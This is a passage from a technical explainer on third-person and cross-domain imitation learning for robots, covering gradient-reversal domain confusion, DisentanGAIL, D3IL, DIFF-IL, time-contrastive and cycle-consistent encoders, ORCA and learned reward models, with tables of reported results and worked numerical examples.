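Gradient reversal lets one ordinary training procedure handle these opposing aims. During training, a neural network passes information forward to produce an output, then passes back gradients, which determine how each weight changes. Stadie and colleagues put a step between the feature extractor and the domain classifier that leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The domain classifier therefore gets better at identifying the domain, while the reversed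 gradient pushes the extractor to remove the information the classifier was using.

The table uses invented numbers for two weights in the feature extractor to show how λ affects which information the features keep. One weight controls how strongly the features depend on the darkness of the background, and the other controls how strongly they depend on the distance from the arm to the target. Each loss column shows how much that loss changes when the weight increases by one unit.

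| Weight on | L_exp | L_dom | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background darkness | −0.2 | −0.5 | Grows | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Distance to target | −0.6 | −0.1 | Grows | Grows | Shrinks |

With λ = 1, the extractor drops the background and keeps the distance, as it should. With λ = 0.1 it keeps both, and with λ = 10 it discards both. It discards the distance at λ = 10 because the distance also helps slightly to identify the domain, since early on only the demonstrator's recordings contain successful reaches.

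Before training begins, someone records both successful and failed runs in the demonstrator's domain. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a sample of the recorded successes and failures.
2. The learner runs its current policy while a camera in its own domain films it. These runs count as "not expert".
3. The algorithm shuffles all the runs together and updates the three networks, using each frame and the frame four steps later.
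4. The learner runs its policy again. Each pair of frames earns a reward of p, the probability of "expert" from the expertise classifier.
5. The algorithm updates the policy to increase this reward, as in GAIL.

The paper's pseudocode uses p as the reward, while its text uses GAIL's form, which here would be −log(1 − p). Both rewards increase with p.

The method needs the recorded failures because without them, every frame from the demonstrator's domain would be labelled expert and every frame from the learner's domain non-expert. The expertise and domain classifiers would then have the same labels, and the extractor would have to make those labels easy for the first to predict and hard for the second. With failures in the data, the expertise classifier can learn to tell good behaviour from bad within a single camera view.

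This makes third-person demonstrations harder to collect than they first appear. For the kitchen robot, someone would have to film a cook chopping carrots badly, in the same kitchen and from the same angle as the good demonstration. A video of good chopping found online wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't come with this matching footage.

### Point mass, reacher and pendulum

Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, using 50-by-50-pixel colour images. The feature extractor was tiny by current standards, with two convolutional layers of five filters each.

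| Task | Goal | Differences between the domains |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Move a point to a target | Camera angle (about 40 degrees), target colour |
| Reacher | Touch a target with a two-jointed arm | Camera angle (about 40 degrees), arm length, target colour |
| Pendulum | Balance a pole | Pole colour |

On average over five runs, the learner found reasonable policies for all three tasks. Training eventually stabilized, but at first it was unstable because the extractor kept removing information that the expertise classifier relied on. A learner given first-person demonstrations did better, though the third-person learner was competitive. A policy trained on first-person data failed badly when moved into the other domain.

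They also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. Without the domain classifier, performance dropped sharply on every task. Using one frame instead of two made only a small difference. No single gap length between the two frames was best for all three tasks, and when the gap was too long, the learner did worse than with one frame. A gap of four steps worked well on all three, so they used it throughout.

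They chose that gap by comparing the learners' true rewards, and they compared values of λ the same way. When λ was too low, learning was slow and the features still revealed the domain. When it was too high, the features lost the information about the task. An engineer who has no reward function for chopping carrots can't run this comparison, and would have to judge the robot by watching it.

In the point task, the final reward fell roughly linearly as the angle between the cameras grew, but the results in the reacher task were more erratic.

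The pendulum task doesn't test viewpoint. The method failed when Stadie and colleagues changed the camera angle, so they changed only the colour of the pole. They attributed the failure to the lack of a target in the image, which left the features with too little information. This makes sense, because an arm touching a target is recognisable from many angles, while an upright pole can look tilted if the camera is tilted. Hiding the viewpoint could then mean hiding whether the pole is upright. In the kitchen, contact between the knife and the carrot might be easier to recognise from a new viewpoint than the angle of the blade.

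They also let pendulum episodes continue after the pole fell. If every step earns a positive reward and a fall ends the episode, a learner can score more by staying up longer, even if the classifier is useless. Fixed-length episodes remove this accidental hint, and Cetin and Celiktutan later adopted them for the same reason.

### What perfect hiding costs

Features that hide the domain perfectly can force the expertise classifier to make mistakes, which is a more fundamental problem than the choice of λ.

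Suppose half of the demonstrator's frames are expert and half are failures, while the learner has just started and has no expert frames. If the features contain no information about the domain, every feature value is equally common in both domains. A classifier that labels all of the demonstrator's frames correctly labels half of them expert. It must therefore also label half of the learner's frames expert, and all of those labels are wrong.

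A different classifier only shifts errors between the two domains. If it labels a fraction q of frames as expert in both domains, with q no more than 0.5, it misclassifies at least 0.5 − q of the demonstrator's frames and q of the learner's, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.5.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this for any classifier that uses shared features. Writing ε for the error rate, Y for the true labels, Z for the features, and the subscripts E and L for demonstrator and learner, their bound is:

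ε_E + ε_L ≥ ½ [ d(Y_E, Y_L) − d(Z_E, Z_L) ]²

The bound applies when the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do. The distance d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the average KL divergence, in bits, from each distribution to the midpoint between them. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

In the example, the proportions of expert and non-expert frames are (½, ½) for the demonstrator and (0, 1) for the learner. Their divergences from the midpoint, (¼, ¾), are 0.208 and 0.415, which average 0.311. The features have the same distribution in both domains, so their distance is zero and the bound is 0.311 / 2 ≈ 0.16. The real minimum is 0.5, so the bound is correct but loose, and Zhao and colleagues note that it is not always tight. For a classifier that makes no mistakes on the demonstrator,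 an earlier step in their proof gives the stronger result that its error on the learner is at least 0.31.

Imitation can still work despite these errors, because the reward only has to rank the learner's better behaviour above its worse behaviour. For example, if half of the learner's frames are mislabelled as expert, but they are the half with the arm closest to the target, the reward still encourages moving the arm toward it.

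But matching the distributions doesn't guarantee that the correct half gets the reward. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which one domain's data lie between −1 and 0, with positive labels above −½, and the other's lie between 1 and 2, with positive labels below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is correct in both. Shifting both sets onto the range from 0 to 1 makes the distributions match perfectly, but it puts the positive labels in the top half for one domain and the bottom half for the other. Every classifier is then wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its error rates in the two domains add up to 1. If the same thing happened with a reaching arm, the learner would be rewarded for moving away from the target. The bound doesn't reveal this problem, because it is zero when both domains have the same proportion of positive labels, as they do here.

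Cetin and Celiktutan raise this objection directly against the 2017 method. In their toy task, an agent has to reach a target state and stay there. Four of the five frames that show the target state come from the demonstrator, as do two of the seven that don't show it. Whether a frame shows the target state therefore gives about 0.2 bits of information about its domain. Features with no information about the domain would have to leave out whether the agent is at the target, which is the only thing in the image that matters for the task.

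They also note that the 2017 algorithm never enforces its constraint. It adds a penalty with a fixed weight, which leaves some domain information in the features, and this information is part of what makes the method usable. The conflict also eases as the learner improves and more of its frames are expert. In the half-and-none example, the conflict disappears once half of the learner's frames are expert, but it returns if the learner does better than that, because matching the demonstrator's mixture would make some good frames look like failures.

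Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used gradient reversal to transfer digit recognition between collections of images. Accuracy on the new collection peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, even as accuracy on the original collection kept rising. The proportions of the digits differed between the collections, as the theory requires, but recognizing digits is very different from learning a robot's reward.

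### Comparing the domains on the same behaviour

One remedy is to compare the domains using recordings of equally unskilled agents. If two arms both move at random, a consistent difference between their images is more likely to come from the domain than from skill.

Cetin and Celiktutan's DisentanGAIL sets two limits on the mutual information between features and domain. The limit is 0.001 bits for random behaviour in both domains, and 0.99 bits for the demonstrations and the learner's own attempts. The higher limit lets the features keep information about skill even when it also reveals the domain.

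The 0.99-bit limit is so permissive that a yes-or-no feature that identified the domain correctly 99.9% of the time would still pass. It still helped in practice, raising the score with a tilted camera from 0.200 to 0.586 when there was no limit on random behaviour. Tighter limits on the demonstrations left less information about the true reward in the features, which is consistent with the objection.

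DisentanGAIL also adjusts its penalty's weight during training instead of fixing λ in advance. For the demonstrations, it multiplies the weight by 1.5 when the estimated information is over the limit and divides it by 1.5 when the estimate is below half the limit. The estimate comes from another neural network. If that network temporarily gets stuck, the extractor can encode the domain in a form the network doesn't detect. Cetin and Celiktutan therefore train two such networks and use the higher estimate.

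They compared several methods on the reaching arm, with 0 for random movement and 1 for the demonstrator:

| Method | Same domain | Camera tilted | Different number of joints | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisentanGAIL | 0.973 | 0.885 | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| DisentanGAIL with the 2017 domain loss | 0.894 | 0.550 | 0.867 | 0.523 |
| 2017 method | 0.251 | 0.278 | 0.185 | 0.235 |
| 2017 method, five times the practice | 0.683 | 0.585 | 0.493 | 0.626 |
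| No protection against domain differences | 0.988 | 0.200 | 0.290 | 0.186 |

The 2017 method scores only 0.251 even when the domains are identical, so much of its disadvantage is unrelated to viewpoint. It uses an older reinforcement learning algorithm and needs more practice. The second row is a fairer test of the objection because it changes only how the method hides the domain. There, the older loss reduces performance a little when the number of joints changes but a lot when the camera tilts. The results come from five experiments with large errors, and they are based on the best performance so far in each run, which makes unstable methods look better than they are.

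The gap was wider on harder tasks that changed both body and appearance. When a seven-jointed arm had to push an object to a target, DisentanGAIL scored 0.901, compared with 0.747 for the version with the 2017 loss and −0.020 for the original 2017 method.

### Keeping what the task needs

Limiting the domain information in the features doesn't determine which other information they should keep. In *Learn what matters*, Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022) use the demonstrations to choose that information before the learner does anything. Their method works on lists of positions and velocities instead of images.

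One method takes pairs of successive states from the demonstration, then makes fake pairs by drawing two of the same states at random. It measures how well each number in the state separates the real pairs from the fake ones, and keeps the numbers that do this best. In a demonstration of running, the body moves forward a little at each step, so its position changes by a small, regular amount in a real pair but can differ widely in a fake one. The method therefore ranks the torso's forward position highest and its height next, without access to the reward.

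This test measures regular change over time, which is only a stand-in for relevance. A kitchen clock would easily pass if the state included it. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention other cases where the test could fail, such as a demonstrator whose transitions are uniformly random or an environment that the agent can only partly observe.

The learner then trains its policy together with a mapping from its own states to the chosen numbers. A flexible enough mapping can make almost any two distributions match, including those of a good runner and a bad one. To prevent this, the mapping treats each state the same way at every time step, and the discriminator compares pairs of successive states. When the researchers gave the discriminator single states instead, performance collapsed, much as it would for the walkers on the ring.

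In tests with three simulated bodies, the hopper and a two-legged walker traveled about half as far as they did when trained on their true rewards, and HalfCheetah traveled about 13% as far. When the method kept only three numbers, the hopper and HalfCheetah lay down and pushed themselves along the floor. With more numbers, they moved more like the demonstrator. The demonstration doesn't show which behavior is right. Franzmeyer and colleagues ask whether a humanoid that imitates a cheetah should crawl like one or just go in the same direction.

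For images, an alternative is to require features that retain enough information to rebuild the picture. Choi, Chae and colleagues took this approach in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (2023) after plotting the features from earlier methods. In the 2017 method's plot, random movements by a two-jointed arm and a three-jointed arm formed separate groups, although they should have overlapped if the features no longer contained domain information. In DisentanGAIL's plot, the learner's random movements never overlapped with expert ones, although some random movements are bound to look expert. Two-dimensional plots like these can distort distances, so they are only suggestive.

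Their method, D3IL, computes separate behaviour features and domain features for every observation, which consists of four successive images. It then swaps them. From the demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's domain, a generator makes images of the learner's robot doing what the demonstrator did. D3IL checks the result in two ways:

- It extracts features from the generated images, which should match the features that went in. If the behaviour features still contained the demonstrator's camera, they would be unlikely to survive the swap unchanged.
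- It swaps the features back and rebuilds the original images. If the features had lost the position of the arm, the rebuilt images would be wrong.

Choi and colleagues added the parts of D3IL one at a time on a task in which a two-jointed arm learned from a three-jointed one. Scores closer to zero are better. Plain adversarial training, close to the 2017 approach, scored −10.7. Rebuilding images and features within each domain raised the score to −6.0, and rebuilding the original images after a swap raised it to −3.0. Encouraging similar features for similar behaviour and domains raised it to −2.8, and checking the features after a swap raised it to −2.6. Nearly all the gain on this task came from the two rebuilding steps, which made sure that the features kept enough information.

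*Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that starting by aligning whole image sequences is too hard. To match a single frame, the features need to capture things like the agent's position and joint angles. A sequence also contains speed and stride length, which differ between bodies.

Their method, DIFF-IL, therefore aligns single frames as well as sequences. A shared encoder turns each frame into features, and a separate decoder for each domain rebuilds the frame from them. One discriminator predicts the domain from the features of a single frame, another predicts it from those of four successive frames, and the encoder learns to produce features that make both predictions fail. Giving the two discriminators equal weight worked best in the tests. When Kim and colleagues used only sequences,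 the learner failed to adapt.

DIFF-IL still starts with mismatched data, since the demonstrator's data contain 50,000 expert frames and 50,000 random ones, while the learner's are all random. It probably works despite this because the decoders penalise the encoder for discarding useful information, and because training never matches the two distributions exactly.

### Turning the features into a reward

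Good features don't guarantee a useful reward. D3IL's feature training already includes a classifier that separates expert from random behaviour, but its output would be an unreliable reward. A learner soon stops moving at random, and the classifier isn't trained on behaviour that is better than random but worse than expert.

Choi and colleagues therefore train another discriminator alongside the policy, as GAIL does, to distinguish the learner's current behaviour from expert behaviour. Its expert examples are the generated images of the learner's robot doing what the demonstrator did. On one task, using this discriminator led to a return of 1,000 in every run, compared with an average of 293 when reusing the original classifier.

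Kim and colleagues found a related problem when expert and random behaviour barely overlap. A classifier can then label anything slightly different from random movement as expert, so the learner gets full reward for its first small improvement and has little incentive to improve further.

DIFF-IL deals with this by labelling each expert frame with its time. A frame at step t of a demonstration with H steps gets the label

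yₜ = (t/H + 1) / 2

which rises from 0.5 at the start to 1 at the end. Random frames get 0. A frame classifier learns to predict these labels in the demonstrator's domain, and a sequence classifier estimates whether four successive frames look expert. The reward combines their outputs, F_frame and F_seq, for the frames that follow the learner's action:

R = −log(1 − F_seq × F_frame)

Suppose F_seq is 0.9 throughout. A frame that looks like the start of the demonstration, with F_frame = 0.5, gives a reward of −log 0.55 ≈ 0.60. A frame from the middle, with F_frame = 0.75, gives about 1.12, and one from the end gives about 2.30. The learner therefore gets more reward by moving further through the task. When Kim and colleagues removed the time labels in two tasks, the learner did noticeably worse in both.

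The time labels assume that later frames are better, which reintroduces a small amount of reward design. This assumption suits an arm reaching for a target or a runner covering ground. It is much less useful for keeping a pole balanced, where every frame looks much the same. It can also encourage shortcuts. Burnwal and colleagues describe an agent that should put a pen in a box but can collect rewards tied to the end of the task by going to the box without the pen. Multiplying by F_seq offers some protection, but only if the sequence classifier detects that the pen is missing.

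DIFF-IL also has more settings to tune than the 2017 method. Kim and colleagues adjusted the strength of its domain losses separately for each environment, and Choi and colleagues list having to tune D3IL's many losses as a limitation. Both groups tested their methods in simulators with a known true reward, which makes it easy to see whether a setting works.

### Different bodies, similar cameras

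Kim and colleagues compared the four image-based methods on pairs of simulated agents. The table gives average true returns over five runs. The scales differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Demonstrator → learner | 2017 method | DisentanGAIL | D3IL | DIFF-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single → double pendulum | 175 | 479 | 9,300 | 9,359 |
| Double → single pendulum | 11 | 27 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
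| Two-jointed → three-jointed arm | −10.09 | −10.05 | −3.99 | −2.27 |
| Three-jointed → two-jointed arm | −9.71 | −6.43 | −3.16 | −3.33 |
| Walker → cheetah | 1.38 | 0.06 | 2.78 | 4.54 |
| Hopper → walker | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 2.01 |

On the pendulums, nearly all of the improvement had arrived with D3IL. DIFF-IL's own contribution is clearest for running, where the bodies differ most.

DisentanGAIL does far worse here than in its creators' tests, where it reached 0.954 of the demonstrator's score on pendulums with different numbers of poles. This may be partly because Cetin and Celiktutan used episodes of 50 steps, while Kim and colleagues used 1,000. Researchers also tend to tune their own methods more than rival ones, so the size of these gaps is less reliable than their direction.

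D3IL also learned a task that neither the earlier imitation methods nor a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the true reward solved. A four-legged ant had to walk through a U-shaped maze, which requires it to control its legs and find the route at the same time. Choi and colleagues first trained a simple moving point to get through the maze, which is easy, and used it as the demonstrator. The ant reached the goal after about a million training steps.

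These results are stronger evidence about differences in bodies than in viewpoints. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose agents with different joints and dynamics over what they call "simple changes in viewpoint or color", so the jump from 175 to 9,359 mostly reflects a second pole. The evidence on viewpoints comes from simpler tests. Choi and colleagues tilted the camera in two reaching tasks, and D3IL beat the 2017 method and DisentanGAIL by wide margins. Cetin and Celiktutan tilted the camera by 14.1 degrees, about a third of the angle Stadie and colleagues had used four years earlier. In all these experiments, both cameras watch the agent from outside, so none tests the kitchen robot's situation, where one camera is across the counter and the other is above the robot's own gripper.

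## Rewarding closeness to a demonstration

GAIL, the 2017 method and D3IL all keep retraining a discriminator as the learner improves, so the reward function keeps changing. An alternative is to fix the reward function before the learner starts and base it on how far the learner's camera image is from the demonstration. Moving the camera changes nearly every pixel, so the comparison uses embeddings instead of raw pixels. An embedding is a short list of numbers, treated as a point in space, that a neural network called an encoder produces from each image. The encoder is trained to place images from the same stage of a task close together, whoever is doing the task and wherever the camera is. The learner then gets more reward the closer its current point is to the demonstration's point for the same moment, or to the point for the final frame.

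A distance to the demonstration can guide a learner that still performs poorly. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* for optimal transport, which compares two sets of states by how far one would have to move to match the other. When the learner and demonstrator visit entirely different states, a discriminator separates them perfectly and gives the learner almost no signal, as happened with the black pixels. A distance still shows which failed attempts came closer to the demonstration. With a good embedding, a robot holding its knife 10 cm from the carrot scores better than one holding it 30 cm away, though neither looks much like the cook.

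### Filming a task with two phones

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained such an encoder without any labels. One person poured a drink while filming it from their own viewpoint, and another walked around them with a second, synchronised phone. Each training example combines three frames:

- The anchor, x_a, comes from one camera.
- The positive, x_p, comes from the other camera at the same moment.
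- The negative, x_n, comes from a different moment in the same recording.

Training adjusts the encoder f until the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative, by at least a margin m:

‖f(x_a) − f(x_p)‖² + m < ‖f(x_a) − f(x_n)‖²

An example's triplet loss is the amount by which it misses this condition. With their margin of 0.2, squared distances of 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative give a loss of 0.1.

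The anchor and positive look different but show the same moment, so the encoder has to ignore viewpoint and lighting. The anchor and negative can look almost identical, so it has to represent whatever changed between them, such as the tilt of the bottle or the level of the liquid. The negatives also keep the encoder from removing viewpoint information by discarding all information, which was the danger with gradient reversal.

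For the reward, let v_t be the embedding of the demonstration's frame t and w_t the embedding of the robot's camera image at the same step:

R = −α ‖w_t − v_t‖² − β √(c + ‖w_t − v_t‖²)

Here α and β are weights and c is a small constant. The second term is a Huber-style loss, which grows in proportion to large distances instead of their squares. If both weights are 1 and c is negligible, moving from a distance of 2 to 1.9 improves the first term by 0.39 and the second by 0.1. Closing the last 0.1 improves the first term by only 0.01 but the second still by 0.1. The squared term therefore drives early learning, and the second term keeps the robot making small corrections at the end.

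The encoder for the pouring task trained on about an hour of footage. A third of it showed people pouring, a third showed people handling cups in other ways, and a third showed robot arms, because the encoder needed to recognise the learner's own body. The demonstration was a single video of a person pouring a liquid. A seven-jointed arm then had to pour beads from one cup into another, starting from random movements. It made ten attempts per round of training and poured consistently after ten rounds. The researchers weighed the beads to measure success but did not use the weight in the reward. With a different demonstration video, learning took 20 rounds.

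They compared encoders by matching frames between videos. Alignment error measures how far the matched frame is from the right stage of the task, and attribute error measures how often the two frames differ on facts such as whether liquid is flowing.

| Encoder | Alignment error | Attribute error | Robot learned to pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras | 18.8% | 21.4% | Yes |
| One camera | 25.8% | 24.3% | No |
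| Trained to recognise shuffled frames | 22.8% | 27.0% | No |
| Standard image-recognition features | 29.8% | 51.9% | No |
| *Random matching* | 28.1% | 54.2% | – |

The one-camera version takes its positive from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, so it is never trained to recognise that two viewpoints can show the same thing. It trained on the same footage and recognised the attributes almost as well, but the robot still failed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use online video, which rarely comes with a second synchronised camera.

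Even the two-camera encoder captured the motion better than the result. It was wrong about whether a hand was touching the container 7.8% of the time, against 49.9% for random matching, but wrong about whether the receiving cup held any liquid 31.5% of the time, against 48.4%. The robot probably succeeded because copying the motion of pouring accurately enough also fills the cup. That isn't true of every task, since a robot can copy the motion of chopping without cutting the carrot.

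The same method taught a simulated arm to move plates between dish racks, also in ten rounds. The demonstration was shown from a bystander's view, while the robot used a first-person camera. This setup is closer to the kitchen robot's situation than any test of D3IL or DIFF-IL. However, the encoder had already been trained on both views, and each new task needed a new encoder.

### Progress at different speeds

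Comparing the learner's frame t with the demonstrator's frame t assumes that both work at the same pace. If the cook finishes in 50 steps and the robot needs 100, the reward at step 50 penalises the robot for being only halfway through. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) removed this dependence on timing so that an agent could learn from demonstrators with several other body types at once.

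Their encoder trains by temporal cycle-consistency, which checks whether a frame can find its way to another video and back:

1. Take frame t of video A and measure its squared distance to every frame of video B in the embedding space.
2. Average the embeddings of video B's frames, weighting each by exp(−squared distance) so that the nearest count most.
3. Measure the squared distance from this average to every frame of video A, and turn the distances into probabilities in the same way.
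4. Calculate the expected frame number, μ. The loss is (μ − t)².

Suppose video A has three frames and the encoder gives them all the same embedding. Every round trip then ends at an expected frame of 2, so the losses for the three frames are 1, 0 and 1. The encoder can reduce the loss only by spreading out the embeddings by stage, in a way that other videos share.

This procedure doesn't require the encoder to hide the body. If one number in the embedding represented progress and another the body, the second would add the same amount to every distance between frames of two videos and cancel out of the weights. It would also subtract the same amount from the reward at every step, which makes no difference when episodes have a fixed length. XIRL can therefore avoid the conflict between hiding the domain and keeping the task, and it needs neither domain labels nor recorded failures.

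The reward uses only the end of the demonstrations. Zakka and colleagues average the embeddings of all the final frames to get a goal g, then reward the learner for being near it:

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

φ(s) is the embedding of the learner's current image, and κ is set so that the reward is roughly −1 at the start of a demonstration and 0 at the goal.

Zakka and colleagues tested this reward on X-MAGICAL, a simulated two-dimensional task in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a marked zone. The agents are three sticks of different lengths and a gripper with two fingers. The long stick can sweep up everything at once, while the gripper usually fetches one piece at a time and takes more than twice as long. With 1,000 demonstrations from each of three agents, the fourth learned the task faster with this reward than with several other learned rewards, including a classifier trained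 to recognise final frames and the weaker, one-camera version of a time-contrastive network. In some cases it learned faster than an agent given the true score at the end of each episode. The results are reported as learning curves over five runs.

An encoder trained on real videos of people also helped a simulated arm learn to push an object. The arm needed less practice than with a method that required people to pair human and robot frames by hand. The experiments did not include training a policy on a real robot. Franzmeyer and colleagues later outperformed XIRL with every pair of X-MAGICAL bodies they tried, but their method used exact positions instead of images and trained for twice as long.

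XIRL also assumes that every demonstration succeeds, as *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) points out. An encoder trained only on successes has no examples of a kitchen where everything looks finished except the carrot.

### The box without the pen

A reward for resembling the end of a demonstration can lead the learner to skip the middle. In an example from Burnwal and colleagues, a robot goes to the box without the pen. The arm fills much of the image and the pen very little, so moving an empty gripper to the box looks a lot like success.

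*Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports this failure in a simulated task where an arm must put a basketball in a basket. The arm soon learned to grasp the ball when the reward covered only the first part of the demonstration, but when the reward covered the whole demonstration, it swept the ball out of view and carried nothing to the basket.

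Suppose the demonstration has ten steps of grasping followed by ten of carrying, and a perfect imitation would receive a reward of 1 per step. The numbers below are invented.

| Behaviour | Reward per grasping step | Reward per carrying step | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps the ball away, then follows the path empty-handed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11.7 | 2.6 |
| Lifts the ball, then drops it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.3 | 4.1 |

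A learner that has just discovered how to lift the ball can't yet carry it, so at γ = 0.99 lifting seems worse than not lifting. Imitating the whole demonstration would earn the most reward, but the learner stops lifting the ball before it learns to carry it. In the boat race, by contrast, circling was the optimal policy.

At γ = 0.8, the later steps hardly count and lifting scores higher. Liu and colleagues therefore start with a low discount factor and raise it as the learner improves. To measure improvement, they match each of the learner's frames to the nearest demonstration frame and find the longest sequence of matches that moves forward through the demonstration. If the matches are to frames 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 4, the longest such sequence is 1, 2, 3, 4, which has length four. If the learner's first k steps follow a demonstration almost as well by this measure as the demonstrations follow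 each other, the discount factor becomes 0.2^(1/k), which is 0.85 for k = 10 and 0.97 for k = 50.

This schedule had the best final success rate on seven of nine simulated manipulation tasks, with ten demonstrations per task. It helped most on tasks such as basketball, where later steps depend heavily on earlier ones. The schedule makes the learner less likely to end up moving an empty gripper to the basket, but the underlying reward stays the same, so doing that still scores well.

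Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward itself in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*. They showed that ordinary optimal transport can give a learner that visits the right states in reverse order the same score as one that visits them in the correct order. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to treating a trajectory as a "bag of states", which records where an agent went but not when. Among methods that do enforce order, one popular kind lets the learner wait at an intermediate stage for most of the episode without losing reward, and another assumes that the learner and demonstrator move at the same pace.

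Huey and colleagues' reward, ORCA, estimates the probability that the learner has covered every demonstration frame in order. Let P(t, j) be the estimated probability that the learner's image at step t matches demonstration frame j, based on the distance between their embeddings. The coverage of the first j frames by step t, written C(t, j), is the larger of two numbers:

- C(t − 1, j), which is the coverage the learner had already reached one step earlier.
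- C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j), which is the coverage of all the frames before j, multiplied by how well the current image matches frame j.

Taking the larger number lets the learner keep credit for stages it has completed, however long they took. The reward at step t is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the match with the last frame, so the learner has to stay at the goal once it gets there.

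A demonstration of the pen task might have three frames: the gripper at the pen, the pen in the gripper, and the pen in the box. A robot that matches each frame with probability 0.9 gets a reward of 0.73. A robot that skips the pen might match them with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.05. A reward based on the last frame alone would be 0.9 for the first robot and 0.6 for the second. ORCA still depends on the encoder detecting the pen. If an empty gripper matches the middle frame with probability 0.8, the robot that skips the pen gets a reward of 0.43.

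When demonstrations contained pauses or ran at a different speed, ORCA averaged 0.50 on ten manipulation tasks, where the demonstrator scores 1, and the best method that matched individual frames averaged 0.11. On four humanoid tasks, ORCA's average return was 43.3, compared with 6.55 for the best such method. The policies had access to exact positions, and only the reward came from images. ORCA can get stuck when a learner rushes and only partly covers a few frames, which may be the essential ones. Huey and colleagues reduce this risk by first training with a reward that makes the learner spend equal time on each stage.

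### Reward models for many tasks

All of these methods need demonstrations of the task being learned. Recent reward models are instead trained on data from many robots and tasks, then score a video against a written instruction such as "pull the drawer out". *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model to predict progress. Frame t of a successful video of T frames is labeled t/T, and every frame of a video paired with the wrong instruction is labeled 0.

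Robot datasets contain few failures, so one method makes some by running videos backwards. Rewinding a video of a robot picking up a cup makes the robot appear to put the cup down or drop it. When a 100-frame video plays to frame 60 and rewinds by 20 frames, the progress labels rise to 0.60 and fall back to 0.40. This suits reversible actions, but a rewound video of chopping would show slices joining back into a carrot, which wouldn't help a model recognise a badly cut one.

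Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 17 simulated tasks that it hadn't trained on. They measured how steadily its reward rose during successful demonstrations, and how well it ranked failures, near-successes and successes by other agents. Both scores are rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Reward model | Progress in successful videos | Ranking of failures and successes |
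|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| ReWiND with every frame's position marked | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Earlier model trained to rank later frames higher | 0.62 | −0.18 |

Performance on successful videos is a poor guide to performance on failures. A model that only tracked elapsed time would score a perfect 1 in the middle column, and marking every frame's position probably improved the score there by letting the model rely on elapsed time. The labels t/T also assume, like DIFF-IL's time labels, that progress is steady, so if the demonstrator pauses for ten seconds, the model learns to count the pause as progress.

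In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) score only the outcome of an attempt, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They took successful videos from a collection covering 22 kinds of robot, and created failures by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure when paired with the instruction to clean the pot. They also added real attempts that people had scored, bringing the training set to 45,072 examples. Training without the artificial failures raised the average error of their smaller model from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

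On 2,831 test videos, their larger model had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh with 0.91. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because it helped create the artificial failures and its reasoning was visible to the people who checked the test labels. All of these general-purpose models are at least a year old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

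Some of the mistakes involved near-misses that a person would catch at once. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that never opened the drawer, and described the gripper closing on the handle and pulling. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the robot held a toy monkey above the towel instead of putting it down there, and 2 out of 5 when the robot did open a drawer.

### Optimising against a reward model

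A wrong score matters more in training than in a test, because the learner repeats whatever scored well. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks with rewards from different sources and measured success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put the monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
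| A person | 75% | 90% |

If the robot already earns the full reward for holding the monkey above the towel, it gains nothing by letting go, which may partly explain why Gemini's reward barely helped on that task. RoboReward's improvement is large, and in simulation more accurate reward models also led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. On the monkey task, the robot still succeeded less often with RoboReward than with human rewards (10 successes against 15), but the difference could be due to chance.

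Zhang and colleagues report that an hour of practice with ReWiND raised a two-armed robot's average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person watched throughout, and when the robot succeeded, they gave it a bonus and ended the attempt. The learned reward contributed, since in simulation, agents that had only the success bonus learned almost nothing. But the robot relied on a person to judge when a task was finished, which is the hardest judgement for a reward model to make.

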